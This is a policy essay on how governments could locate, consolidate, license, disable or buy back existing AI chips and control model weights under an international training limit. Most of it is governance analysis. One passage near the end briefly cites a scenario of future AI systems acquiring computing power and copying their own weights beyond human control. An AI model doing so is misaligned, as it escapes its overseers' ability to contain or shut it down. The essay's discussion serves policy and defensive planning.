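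The deadlines closely match the time a prohibited training run would take, but only for the smallest clusters in each size range. A cluster of 900 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days but escape the search until Day 100. By then it could have performed about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the computation used for DeepSeek-V3. That is still under 2% of the computation used in the largest runs of 2025, so a delay of a few months seems tolerable if the authority eventually finds the cluster.

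The two-year search is harder to reconcile with the agreement's main text, which gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster. The agreement may mean that all owners must report from the first day, and that the authority then spends two years looking for those who did not. The appendix supports this reading, since under it authorities should have reports of all covered clusters by Day 100. But the main text requires governments to find the clusters whether or not the owners report them, so a government that had searched honestly would be in breach on Day 121 if a start-up still had 20 undeclared H100s.

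If nearly every member were technically in breach, a breach that pointed to a secret programme would be harder to recognise. The drafters could fix this by keeping the 120-day deadline for reports and large sites, and requiring governments only to keep searching diligently for the rest. They describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study, so this change would be consistent with the plan's intent.

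The deadline may also be too short to move the chips. Scher and colleagues think authorities could find large data centres within days or weeks, but concede that moving chips could take longer if the receiving sites had to expand. If 5% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents were in clusters small enough to move, the receiving sites would need about a gigawatt of spare power, including cooling. Governments could store the chips switched off in the meantime, but the owners would then lose the remote access that makes the plan tolerable.

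A staged search also gives people time to hide chips. Scher and colleagues raise this problem with a slower version, which would allow ten days for clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 for those above 10,000. Their faster timetable has the same weakness. The owner of 500 chips would know that inspectors were unlikely to arrive for weeks, and could use the time to scatter the chips among several buildings.

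Searching for clusters of every size at once would send inspectors to thousands of small offices while a cluster of 100,000 H100s could break the training ban in under three hours, so staging the search still seems better. Small owners would also have to report their chips and obey the rule against splitting clusters from the start. Governments would probably need months to negotiate the agreement, which would give anyone who wanted to hide chips plenty of warning before Day 1. Preparation may therefore matter more than the order of the search. The drafters want governments to be tracking every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect.

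### Paying owners to cooperate

Governments could also pay owners to come forward. Scher and colleagues suggest buying chips outright and installing them in monitored facilities, or letting owners keep control of their chips but house them there with subsidised electricity. A government could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repaired them for use at an unmonitored site. They think such schemes could account for a large share of the domestic effort and would be most useful for clusters of about 100 chips or fewer.

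They do not propose prices or a budget, but at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying 1% of the world's computing capacity would cost roughly $6 billion. Older chips should be cheaper because they have lost much of their resale value.

Electricity subsidies would be a much weaker incentive. An H100 running all year uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $610 at ten cents each. The university laboratory would save less than $15,000 a year on chips that cost about $750,000. That might persuade an owner who only disliked the paperwork, but probably not one who wanted to avoid inspectors.

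Buying chips outright gives owners a stronger reason to come forward, but it may attract the wrong ones. A generous fixed price would appeal to someone with a rack of outdated chips but have little appeal for someone running a secret project. Governments would need to set prices by model and condition, and pay more for broken chips than repair shops do. The results of firearm buybacks give some idea of how much payment changes owners' behavior. Payment would also do little to reassure a foreign government, whose main fear is that the state itself is hiding chips.

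### How the plan could fail

Smuggled chips would be among the hardest to collect because, as Barnett points out, investigators may have no formal records to trace them by. Foreign governments could not easily run sting operations in China, so the coalition would have to rely heavily on the Chinese government's search for the chips there, supplemented by foreign intelligence and whistleblower reports.

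Governments may also hide chips. Barnett warns that a state expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to let foreigners into military data centres. The draft partly addresses this by allowing more automated monitoring and less foreign access at sensitive sites, but that helps only if the government declares the site.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s. On the same assumptions as before, that cluster would exceed the training ban's limit in just over two days, but would take about three years to match the largest runs of 2025. Consolidation would thus slow a cheating government considerably without stopping it. The delay would be shorter if the government had several hidden sites or better training methods.

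Countries outside the agreement could cause similar trouble. Barnett thinks that the coalition might manage a few of them through diplomatic or economic pressure, but that too much untracked hardware in such countries could make the whole effort infeasible. The draft would deny them new chips but would not affect the ones they already had.

Governments could act now to make a future round-up of chips easier. Barnett recommends restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent computing power through the cloud. This would reduce the number of small clusters, which are the slowest to find, without taking chips from anyone who already has them. It would also make start-ups and universities more dependent on the few large companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity.

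Even a successful round-up would leave the chips in working order. A government that decided to abandon the agreement could expel the inspectors and start training, despite the rule about 12 months' notice. With 100,000 H100s at one site, it could match the largest training runs of 2025 in about two months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if countries had instead dismantled their chips and chip factories.

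The drafters accept the shorter warning time because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and expect strong verification and the threat of enforcement to deter most governments. Other countries would at least know where the chips were and could disable them more easily. The drafters also mention devices that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, but leave them out of the agreement. Anyone who doubts deterrence would work has reason to prefer disabling the chips before a government can change its mind.

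## The case for disabling chips where they are

If AI chips could work only with a government's permission, the government might not need to move them or take them from their owners. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a "controllable pause button" for hardware already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Four included kill switches and three included licences enforced by a chip's firmware, but only one, the draft by Scher and colleagues, would consolidate chips.

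A chip that needed regular permission would stop working when the permission ran out, even if nobody knew where it was. That would make it much less useful to a smuggler. But someone would first have to add this requirement to the millions of chips that work without it.

### How offline licensing works

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing system that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update. The system is called offline licensing because a chip can check its licence without an internet connection.

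Each chip has a unique device number. The owner sends these numbers to a regulator, which may also ask where the chips are and what they are for. If the regulator approves, it issues a small file for each chip, containing the device number, a licence number and the amount of use allowed. The regulator signs the file with a secret cryptographic key. The chip's firmware holds the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot create one.

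When the chip starts up, it confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware and then looks for a licence. It checks the licence's signature and device number, so a licence for one chip won't work on another. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used, which prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. The chip then runs normally while a meter counts down the licence's allowance. At zero it halts and looks for another licence, and it does no more work until the owner supplies one.

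Each licence allows a chip a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its operations, so the licence expires through use rather than on a fixed date. In Petrie's example, the limit is 10¹⁵ cycles, and a chip running at two billion cycles a second would reach it in just under six days. The regulator would decide whether to renew the licence, because a manufacturer might be reluctant to refuse its own customers. The manufacturer could distribute the approved files.

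Owners who keep their chips offline for security could continue to do so. They could email the device numbers to the regulator, and someone could carry the new licences into the building on a drive.

To stop a chip, the regulator withholds the next licence. This is more reliable than sending an "off" signal, which might never reach a chip in a shielded room, but it is slower. Petrie thinks existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of secure memory in which to record used licences. A chip that could record 100 licences over five years would need each to last about 18 days. An owner who had just started one licence and had another in reserve could therefore keep using the chip for about five weeks after the regulator decided to stop it.

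That delay would matter little to a government trying to make smuggled chips worthless, but it could be serious in an emergency. In five weeks, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than half the computation in the largest training runs of 2025. The regulator could shorten the delay by requiring proof that an owner had used its old licences before issuing more. Chips could also request new permission each time they started up, though that would make the system more complicated.

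### Getting the firmware onto existing chips

In 2024 Petrie estimated that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. In the best case, manufacturers could offer the update for new and existing chips within a year. Nvidia's public documentation suggested that the H100 already had the main security features the update required, including one that blocks a return to older firmware.

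*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published later that year, was more cautious. It allowed one to three years and judged firmware licences very unlikely to hold up against a state, though security cameras might partly make up for this.

The technology does not seem to have advanced much since. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari judged that licensing based on the security features of current chips was feasible in the near term, but that a version able to resist determined attackers still needed research and development. The basic idea is already in commercial use, as Intel sells processors with features that customers can unlock later. The technology still lacks protection against an owner who has the chip in his own building and wants to defeat the lock.

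Such an owner could also decline the update. Petrie would prefer a law compelling owners to install it. The chip could then send a signed report showing which firmware it was running and that it could no longer go back to an older version. The authority would need something like a register to know who had failed to report.

If the law could not compel owners to install the update, Petrie suggests making it a condition of favourable treatment for future chip exports, or of keeping a warranty. The export condition could get many old chips updated, because the largest owners keep buying new ones and would not want to lose that treatment. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement for overseas neoclouds shows that a dominant supplier can impose such conditions, though not yet for software that can switch chips off.

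Conditions on new purchases would put less pressure on Google, which designs its own chips, and on a company that already had all the chips it wanted. They would have no effect on someone who bought smuggled chips from a dealer in China and never expected to buy from Nvidia directly. Warranties would provide little leverage over owners of chips that are several years old. The conditions would probably capture a large share of existing computing power, but mostly in chips the authorities could have found anyway.

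Bundling the licensing firmware with security patches would have the weakness already noted for monitoring software, especially as a secret cluster with no internet connection has less need of patches. It could also make model weights easier to steal, because owners who refused the licence would be left running them on unpatched chips.

### Recalling and refitting older chips

Adding hardware would give stronger protection than firmware alone. Aarne and Petrie propose a tamper-resistant processor for new chips, and suggest that after a census of existing chips, governments could recall some and fit them with it too. Each refitted chip would also need a connection that let the processor control it, and an enclosure that detected tampering and disabled the chip. Inspectors could fit this equipment to single chips or whole servers.

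With better hardware, the licence could cover only some of a chip's uses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a chip could always allow a basic set of safe actions and require a licence only for the rest. A company that missed a renewal might then lose the ability to train a large model while its existing services kept running.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. The earlier estimate of a year or two makes the large assumption that authorities already know where the chips are. A refit requires the owner to declare the chips and then either send them away or let inspectors in, so authorities would still have to find owners who refuse to cooperate.

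Refitting chips also involves a trade-off between speed and security. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that refitting would make governments less dependent on the chip designers, but that an attacker may find it easier to separate added hardware from the chip than to defeat something built into it.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of tiny locks into the silicon of new chips. Each lock would control some essential operation and need its own licence, so a thief would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand locks would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. Nobody could add them to a chip after manufacture. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip companies started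 now, the controls would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

Until then, the number of chips without controls would keep growing, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns. If chip sales keep doubling every nine months, each nine months of delay will roughly double the number of these chips to be refitted, collected or left without controls later.

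Ignoring existing uncontrolled chips may be reasonable if the aim is only to keep a rival behind. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that once every new chip has controls, the uncontrolled share of computing power will fall as new chips replace old ones. At the same growth rate, that share would be about 6% after three years. But that 6% would include all of today's chips that still worked, which would be more than enough for a secret training run.

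### Switching chips off by hand

A government could act quickly without waiting for any of this technology. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological hurdles to controls at the level of a whole data centre, including kill switches. They give controls built into chips their lowest rating for readiness.

The simplest method is to unplug the data centre from its main and backup power supplies. Inspectors could confirm this from outside by measuring the site's power draw, provided they knew about any on-site generators. If the building also housed ordinary servers that people depended on, the operator could unplug only the AI servers and let inspectors confirm it in person or by camera. The operator could even take the chips out of their racks and stack them on a table, where inspectors could easily see that they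 were not running.

Power measurements would work better for large owners than for small ones. Five thousand H100s draw about 3.5 megawatts before cooling, and a power company would notice if that demand disappeared or came back. The university laboratory's three servers would barely change a science building's power consumption. Monitoring a small owner would require a camera or regular visits, and moving the servers might be cheaper.

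Power-down is the MIRI draft's fallback when verification fails. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be reliable, but only for chips in monitored facilities. It is also easy to reverse, so somebody has to keep watching the chips for as long as the restriction lasts.

A less drastic option is to restrict the connections between chips so that they can run models but not train large ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in 2024. Training it in the usual way would require each group of 128 H100s to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second. Carrying the text of questions and answers when the model is running would take only about 85 kilobytes per second.

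The example therefore caps each group's outside connection at 125 kilobytes per second. Even if better methods reduced the training traffic 10,000-fold, it would still be about 100 times too large for the connection. Loading the model through this connection would take 75 days, so operators would need a switch that let them use a faster connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras to make sure nobody changed them.

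This would let owners go on running existing models, which makes it far less costly than a shutdown. But it was designed to prevent very large training runs, and a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about three months without using its outside connection. Enforcing that limit would require much smaller groups, which might struggle to run the largest models.

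Destroying chips would remove the need to watch them, but replacing the stock that existed worldwide at the end of 2025 would cost about $600 billion at that year's prices. Inspectors can certify the destruction of only the chips that owners present, so a government would still have to find the rest.

### Who would hold the switch

Nvidia argued in a 2025 public statement that chips should not have kill switches, because a built-in way to disable a chip is a security weakness. The Chip Security Act would not require a kill switch.

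Supporters of off-switches acknowledge much of this danger. Petrie notes that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys used to issue licences, the chips would be permanently disabled. A thief who copied the keys could issue unlimited licences. Petrie would keep backups in several places, use different keys for different batches of chips and require several parties to approve each licence. He would also make licences last for days, so that a network failure did not immediately shut down a data centre. But the longer a licence lasts, the longer a cheat can keep using the chips after the regulator cuts him off.

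Petrie concedes that a flaw in the locks might also block legitimate work, though he thinks the testing that chip designers already do would reduce this risk. Even if only one chip in 10,000 wrongly stopped each day, an operator with 100,000 chips would have ten stoppages a day, and a single stopped chip can interrupt a training run that uses thousands.

Nvidia's argument seems strongest against a system with one set of keys or a secret design. It is weaker against an openly documented system that outside experts have tested, but nobody has yet built one for AI chips and shown that it is safe.

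Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political. Whoever could withhold licences would have power over every country that relied on the chips, and many governments would not accept this. A hospital system in Malaysia, for example, might depend on chips that officials in Washington could disable during a trade dispute. Foreign buyers would have good reason to look for chips that could not be disabled remotely, even if those chips were slower.

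Several governments could share control of the licences, but it would be hard to choose a voting rule. If every government had to approve a licence, any one of them could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, a government that wanted to cheat could license its own chips. A majority vote would avoid both problems in an agreement with many members, but not in one that is essentially between the United States and China.

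Two rivals might instead install shut-off devices in each other's clusters. Aarne and Petrie discuss a related arrangement in which each side builds the tamper-resistant enclosures for the other's chips, and so has a strong incentive to make them hard to defeat. They would not have each side build the other's licence-enforcing processor, because the builder could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to restrict the other side's chips in unexpected ways.

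Reciprocal shut-off devices would openly give each side a similar power. If China expelled inspectors and began a prohibited training run, the United States could disable the cluster within minutes without bombing it. China would physically control the building and might remove the device first, but the attempt would at least warn the United States. The greater risk is that a government planning to break the agreement would shut off the other side's chips before the other side suspected anything, and then start training while its competitor could not.

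## The case against compulsion

Opponents of compulsion would leave existing chips with their owners and focus on new sales, where a government can set terms before the buyer has the hardware. Those owners could still volunteer for monitoring, and governments could pay them to do so.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, comes close to this position. It recommends giving foreign buyers easier access to American technology if they agree to verification, and reserving penalties for persistent offenders. It also recommends more investigators for the Bureau of Industry and Security, including some stationed in the places smugglers ship through. The paper is about new exports, so applying its arguments to chips already in use takes some inference.

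The chip industry's best-known objections are to measures other than compelled surrender or registration. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to tracking exported chips, and Nvidia objected to kill switches, but a law could require owners to report their chips without requiring either. It is unclear whether any civil-liberties group has taken a position on registering AI chips.

### Driving chips out of sight

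Someone with 40 H100s might answer a voluntary survey honestly, but say nothing once an honest answer could mean losing the hardware. Owners may also act before a law passes. *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* (Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson, 2021) mentions that repeated gun buybacks could lead people who fear stricter laws to stockpile guns, but doesn't measure this effect. If it exists, voluntary chip programmes would carry some of the same risk, because owners could see them as a first step towards compulsion.

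CSIS worries that buyers will turn to suppliers outside American control. It notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet, partly over concerns that the US could control the jet through its software. In the 1990s the US government backed the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys it could access, and European and Asian firms responded by marketing more private alternatives. If customers abandoned American AI chips, US authorities would know less about the world's stock of AI chips than they do now.

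These examples are a better argument against built-in locks and tracking than against a register. Foreign buyers distrusted the F-35 and the Clipper chip because of what was built into them, whereas registering a chip adds nothing to it.

### A list for confiscation

A register would show officials where the chips are if a later government decided to take them. Gun owners have long made this argument about firearm registers.

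The best support for the argument that registering AI chips could lead to stricter controls comes from people who favour registration. Aarne and Petrie suggest a fairly low threshold, partly because it would be much easier to extend oversight to small holdings later if they were already registered. Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path to their agreement in which the United States and China start by tracking hardware and making limited declarations, and negotiate consolidation two stages later. They point out that restrictive treaties often begin with declarations. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, countries provided inventories of their large warships, and the treaty listed the ones they had to scrap.

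Those governments had at least negotiated both duties together. An owner who complies with a law that only requires registration has no say in how officials may use the information under a later law. Congress could forbid officials from using the register to seize chips, but a later Congress could repeal the ban. The Constitution would still require compensation if the government took the chips.

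A register adds little to this danger for the largest owners, since officials can find a data centre with 100,000 chips without one. It adds much more for a university laboratory with three servers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which discusses an international chip registry, suggests limiting tracking to types or quantities of chips that raise fewer privacy concerns for individuals. A higher threshold would answer much of the objection, but it would miss more small clusters.

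### Costs for lawful owners

Compulsion would mainly burden people who obey the law, because those who hide their chips would escape it. Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, made a similar argument about gun buybacks in 2019. He expected criminals to keep their guns, or to hand in broken ones and spend the money on new ones. With chips, the problem is partly jurisdiction, because American owners would register their chips while those smuggled into China stayed there.

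Lawful owners' declarations do help investigators find hidden chips, though. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips, declarations and other records left investigators 160 to look for. The paperwork is therefore useful if the authority has the staff to follow up.

Consolidation is harder to defend in this way. Once the university laboratory has declared its servers, moving them to another building does not help reveal anyone else's. The move makes sense only if the government also needs to check what the laboratory does with its chips. The cost argument therefore gets stronger as the law requires more of owners whom nobody suspects.

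### What could replace compulsion

One alternative to compulsion is to offer only the paid hosting that Scher and colleagues propose alongside compulsory reporting. The offer might need to include space, cooling and maintenance as well as cheap electricity.

A government or manufacturer could also offer trade-ins, such as $5,000 off a new chip for each working H100. The university laboratory would get $120,000 in discounts for its 24 chips, and the manufacturer could check their serial numbers before destroying them or sending them to a monitored site. This would replace untracked chips with tracked ones, but it would also give the laboratory more computing power, which is a drawback if the government wants to slow AI development rather than just stop smuggling.

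Conditions on new sales could reach many more chips. For example, a manufacturer could refuse to supply a company until it had declared every AI chip it already owned. Like licensing firmware, this would not reach the chips of owners who never planned to buy again. Such a condition is legally voluntary, but it would feel much like compulsion to a customer with no other good supplier.

Barnett's proposal to steer small buyers towards the cloud would also not affect chips that people already own, though a new laboratory might not be able to buy any. CSIS wants the government to require cloud companies to verify their customers, as banks do, to make it harder for foreign developers to get around export controls by renting American computing power. So even this relatively voluntary programme depends on compulsory rules for the companies that own most of the chips.

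### What voluntary gun buybacks collected

American cities have tried voluntary collection many times with guns. In 1974 Baltimore paid $50 for each gun, asked no questions and collected about 13,500. The police commissioner sought federal money to continue, but the agency he asked refused, arguing that people would buy guns for less than $50 and sell them to the police at a profit. A chip buyback that paid the same price for every model of chip would invite the same trade.

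Most later programmes were much smaller. Ferrazares and colleagues identified 339 buybacks in 277 cities between 1991 and 2015, which typically paid $25 to $450 a gun. The median buyback collected 157 guns, and the median rate was about four guns per 10,000 county residents. At the national average of about 1.2 guns per person, that rate amounts to roughly one in every 3,000 guns in the county.

The sellers and their guns were also unrepresentative. Ferrazares and colleagues cite earlier research showing that most participants come from groups with a low risk of crime, and that the guns tend to be older and in worse condition than average. At a 1992 buyback in Seattle, the average participant was 51 years old and 17% of the guns didn't work. Anderson, who co-wrote the paper with Ferrazares, told Pew Charitable Trusts (2022) that a gun inherited from a grandfather is unlikely to be used in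 a later crime, and he blamed "the voluntary nature of these things".

Ferrazares and colleagues used police data covering 94 buybacks in 43 cities to compare changes in gun crime in cities that held buybacks with changes in cities that did not. They found no evidence that buybacks reduced gun crime. In the journal version, Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson (2025) rule out, with 95% confidence, a fall of more than 1.2% in the year after a buyback. The 2021 paper also found a rise of about 7% in the first two months, but this was not statistically significant under an alternative test. Death records showed no effect on gun homicides or suicides. The Charles Koch Foundation helped fund the research.

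Other reviews are similarly discouraging, though less definite. The Trace (2023) reports that the most rigorous studies have found little evidence of significant reductions in shootings, homicides or suicides. Many evaluations only count guns and participants, because good local data on violence and gun ownership is scarce. A review described by The Journalist's Resource found a possible small benefit in preventing suicide among older white men, but none for homicide. According to the review, anonymity makes it hard to study what happens to participants.

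These results don't show that removing guns is useless. *Gun Buyback Programs in the United States* (Charbonneau, 2023) points out that a real effect could go undetected because people hand in so few of the local guns. If removing one gun in 3,000 reduced gun crime proportionally, gun crime would fall by about 0.03%, far too little for the study to detect.

Boston's 2006 gun buyback suggests that design may matter. The city paid $200 a gun, required proof of residence, and put its drop-off points and advertising in high-crime areas. It collected 1,019 handguns, and shootings fell by 30% over the next four years. But the buyback was part of a broader campaign against crime, so nobody can say how much of the fall it caused.

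These results reinforce the worry that paying for surrendered chips would attract owners of outdated or broken ones but few people running secret projects. Following Boston's example, a government could pay well only for recent, working chips and advertise to the kinds of owners missing from its records. It could not easily offer anonymity, because it would want serial numbers and probably an account of where the chips had been.

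The comparison with guns is weaker for big companies. Low-risk owners hand in guns that were unlikely to hurt anyone, but the cloud companies most able to join a voluntary chip register also own the hardware for the largest training runs. If those runs are the main concern, a register that covered only five companies would be very useful, though it would do little to expose a hidden cluster because it would mostly list chips that officials could already find.

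### Whether old chips still matter

The last argument for leaving existing chips alone is that they will soon be obsolete. The median time between a chip's release and its last frontier training run is 3.9 years. By that measure, the H100, released in 2022, is about to go out of use for frontier training. A government that controlled new sales could wait for the rest of today's stock to become obsolete too.

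Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and that voluntary submission is inadequate because of refusals and mistrust between rivals. Even a programme that covered 99% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would miss 200,000. An organisation that controlled all of those at a single site could match the largest training runs of 2025 in about a month.

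The draft agreement would let people keep groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so it tolerates some unmonitored chips when they are scattered. A better measure of the danger is how many unmonitored chips one organisation could use together, which depends partly on progress in distributed training.

Compulsion alone would not solve the problem of trust either. If China suspects the American government of hiding chips, a law enforced by that government will not reassure it. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger and also rely on foreign inspectors and intelligence. They are in effect arguing for compulsory inspection, which requires the power to enter buildings without their owners' consent.

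Scher and colleagues have the stronger argument about ageing itself if the aim is to prevent any model above a certain level of capability. Old chips fall behind new ones, but better training methods let the same chips produce more capable models. With 2025 methods, the hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s in the earlier example would need about three years to match that year's largest training runs. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the cluster could train an equally capable model in about six weeks in 2028.

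The chips would probably still work, too. About 98% would last five years at the American supercomputing centre's failure rate. Electricity for all 5,000 would cost only about $3 million a year, excluding cooling, so a secret project would have little reason to switch them off because newer chips were more efficient.

Whether this matters depends on what the government is trying to prevent. In 2029, someone who secretly matched the largest models of 2025 would be far behind the leading companies if those companies were still free to advance. Controlling new sales therefore looks sufficient for most purposes if a government only wants to keep a rival behind. Barnett accepts that extensive tracking is less useful to governments willing to accept much less assurance. Under a worldwide limit on training, however, whoever ran the hidden cluster could overtake everyone who obeyed the rules.

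Waiting may also make old chips harder to find. As big companies replace their hardware, they may sell some of it to smaller owners, including owners abroad. Barnett expects AI hardware to spread in absolute numbers unless governments intervene, even if most computing power stays in large data centres. Sales conditions could limit this by requiring buyers to report when they resell or scrap chips, but companies that have already bought chips would have to be persuaded or compelled to accept the new terms.

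A chip's age matters even less for running a model that has already been trained. A few servers bought in 2023 can still run a capable model with public weights, whatever happens to new chip sales.

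## Model weights: what surrender means when copies are free

A government that wants to stop people from using a trained model has to control access to its weights. Ordering the holder to surrender them achieves little by itself, because the holder can hand over the file and keep a copy.

### Why a file is different from a chip

If the university laboratory sends its three servers to a state warehouse, it has three fewer servers. If it sends a drive containing a model, it may have lost nothing. One terabyte, roughly the size of the leading open models, takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits per second. Copying leaves no gap in an inventory for an auditor to find. (Pathogens pose a similar problem, since a laboratory can grow more from any sample it keeps.)

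Training creates many copies of the weights even if nobody is trying to cheat. Barnett notes that developers usually spread many instances of the weights across different chips and save many checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model. If each instance occupies 128 chips, a training run on 10,000 chips would hold about 78 copies at once, and daily checkpoints over two months would add 60 more. The later checkpoints might be nearly as capable as the finished model.

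A developer could keep tamper-proof logs of all these copies. Barnett doubts that this would be enough, because someone might still extract the weights through a side-channel attack, which uses physical signals such as a chip's power use to recover secret data. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. In August 2026, he called the verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem".

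How much a surviving copy matters depends on why the government wants the model deleted. If a regulator is punishing a company for misusing its customers' photos, a forgotten backup does little harm as long as the company stops using the model. If the government fears that the model could help cause a catastrophe, even one remaining copy may defeat the order's purpose.

### One developer with secured weights

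The easiest model to control is one its developer has never released. A registration law could require the developer to report the model's existence, the location of each copy and which employees have access. The authority could also record the weight file's cryptographic hash, a short string computed from its contents, and use it to recognise an exact copy elsewhere. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so this would miss a copy that someone had compressed or trained further.

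Depositing a copy with the government would let officials test the model and preserve evidence, but it would not stop the developer from using the copies it kept. It would also give thieves another place to steal the weights. A stricter form of custody would require the developer to encrypt every copy and let the authority hold the key. That works only if nobody has kept an unencrypted copy, which the authority could not verify, just as it could not verify that every copy had been deleted.

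Limiting how fast data can leave the building would help more. At 125 kilobytes per second, the cap researchers proposed to prevent large training runs, transferring one terabyte of weights would take about 93 days. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut that to 23 days. An employee could also still carry them out on a drive.

An order to delete the weights would probably work if the developer meant to obey it. Prosecutors could threaten executives with prison for lying, and investigators could interview the staff who had managed the copies. But Barnett thinks it could be infeasible to prove to foreign governments that every copy was gone, even if it was. If a company had created a catastrophically dangerous model, he would therefore want authorities, at a minimum, to monitor what the company ran on its chips and watch for attempts to move the weights elsewhere. This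 could still fail if someone had copied the weights before the monitoring began.

A developer can also retrain a model it has deleted. LexBlog, discussing deletion orders in consumer-protection cases, notes that large companies can rebuild a lost model in days or weeks. For a frontier developer, the delay depends mainly on its chips. On the assumptions used earlier, 100,000 H100s could repeat the computation for DeepSeek-V3 in a little over nine hours, and the computation for the largest training runs of 2025 in about two months. Erasing a dangerous model would therefore delay the developer only briefly unless the government also restricted its training.

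### A few known recipients

Developers sometimes share unreleased weights with a cloud company or an outside testing organisation. A government could require developers to register each recipient before sending the file, and require recipients to store it securely and not to share it. The developer could also make a different small, harmless change to each recipient's copy, so that a leaked file might reveal who leaked it.

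Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading beyond a limited group, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied them further. The uncertainty grows with the number of recipients. If an authority is 95% confident that each of 20 recipients has deleted every copy, and the chances are independent, the probability that all 20 have done so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 99% confidence in each, it is about 82%.

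A register of recipients is most useful before the developer shares the weights, when officials can still limit the number of copies. After that, its main use is to help investigators identify whom to question.

### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model, thousands of people may download it, and nobody has a full list of them. A register of holders would mostly contain companies and universities willing to obey the law. Compelled surrender would be almost pointless, since anyone who handed over the file could download it again.

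A ban on possession could do somewhat more. The main hosting sites would probably remove the model, and businesses would stop using it openly. Police could also charge someone if they found a copy while investigating another crime. The ban would not affect people who hold copies in countries without a similar law.

Someone who ignored the ban would need relatively little hardware to run a large model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them have 1.28 terabytes, enough to load a one-terabyte model. The MIRI draft would leave a cluster of that size outside monitored facilities. Barnett writes that to contain a dangerous model after its release, governments would have to consolidate and monitor even the small clusters that could run it, which may be prohibitively difficult.

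Barnett also considers future AI systems that could acquire computing power and copy their own weights to new servers. A surrender order would do little then, because there might be no person or company controlling the copies. A RAND report he cites explores countermeasures as extreme as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the global internet, but he thinks even these might not work.

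### What American deletion orders have required

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has ordered several companies to delete models. The orders concern privacy and cover models far less powerful than the ones that worry Barnett, but they show what a regulator has been able to demand and check.

The first case involved Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data deceptively. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 gave the firm ten days from its effective date to delete the data and "any algorithms or equations" derived even partly from it. The firm also had ten days to provide a sworn list of everyone with whom it had shared the information, and 30 days to swear that it had deleted everything. It had to let the FTC copy relevant records and inspect its computer equipment.

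These terms were strict, but the firm had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, and Research Live (2019) described the order's effect as unclear. Settlements that the FTC accepted for public comment in July 2019 also required the firm's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, and the app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, to destroy algorithms derived from the same data.

Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, was still in business when the FTC acted. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete any models it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. The company had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury and file a sworn report on its compliance a year after the order. The FTC could demand further records, interview employees who agreed to talk, and send investigators posing as customers.

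By the time it filed the report, the company had changed its name to Paravision. Its one sentence on the deletion confirmed that it had sent the FTC the required statements on time. The report is evidence only that the company told the FTC it had destroyed the algorithms, though the law firm Mintz (2024) cites it as proof that FTC orders have led to such destruction. The company's claim is probably true, since Paravision sells face recognition to governments and businesses and had a lot to lose by lying. It also had other training data, and reported that it had not used the Ever data to train the products it was selling.

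The FTC announced that a court approved similar terms in March 2022 for WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children. The companies again had 90 days to delete the affected models and swear they had done so. According to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), the duty covered any model developed even partly with children's personal information from the app.

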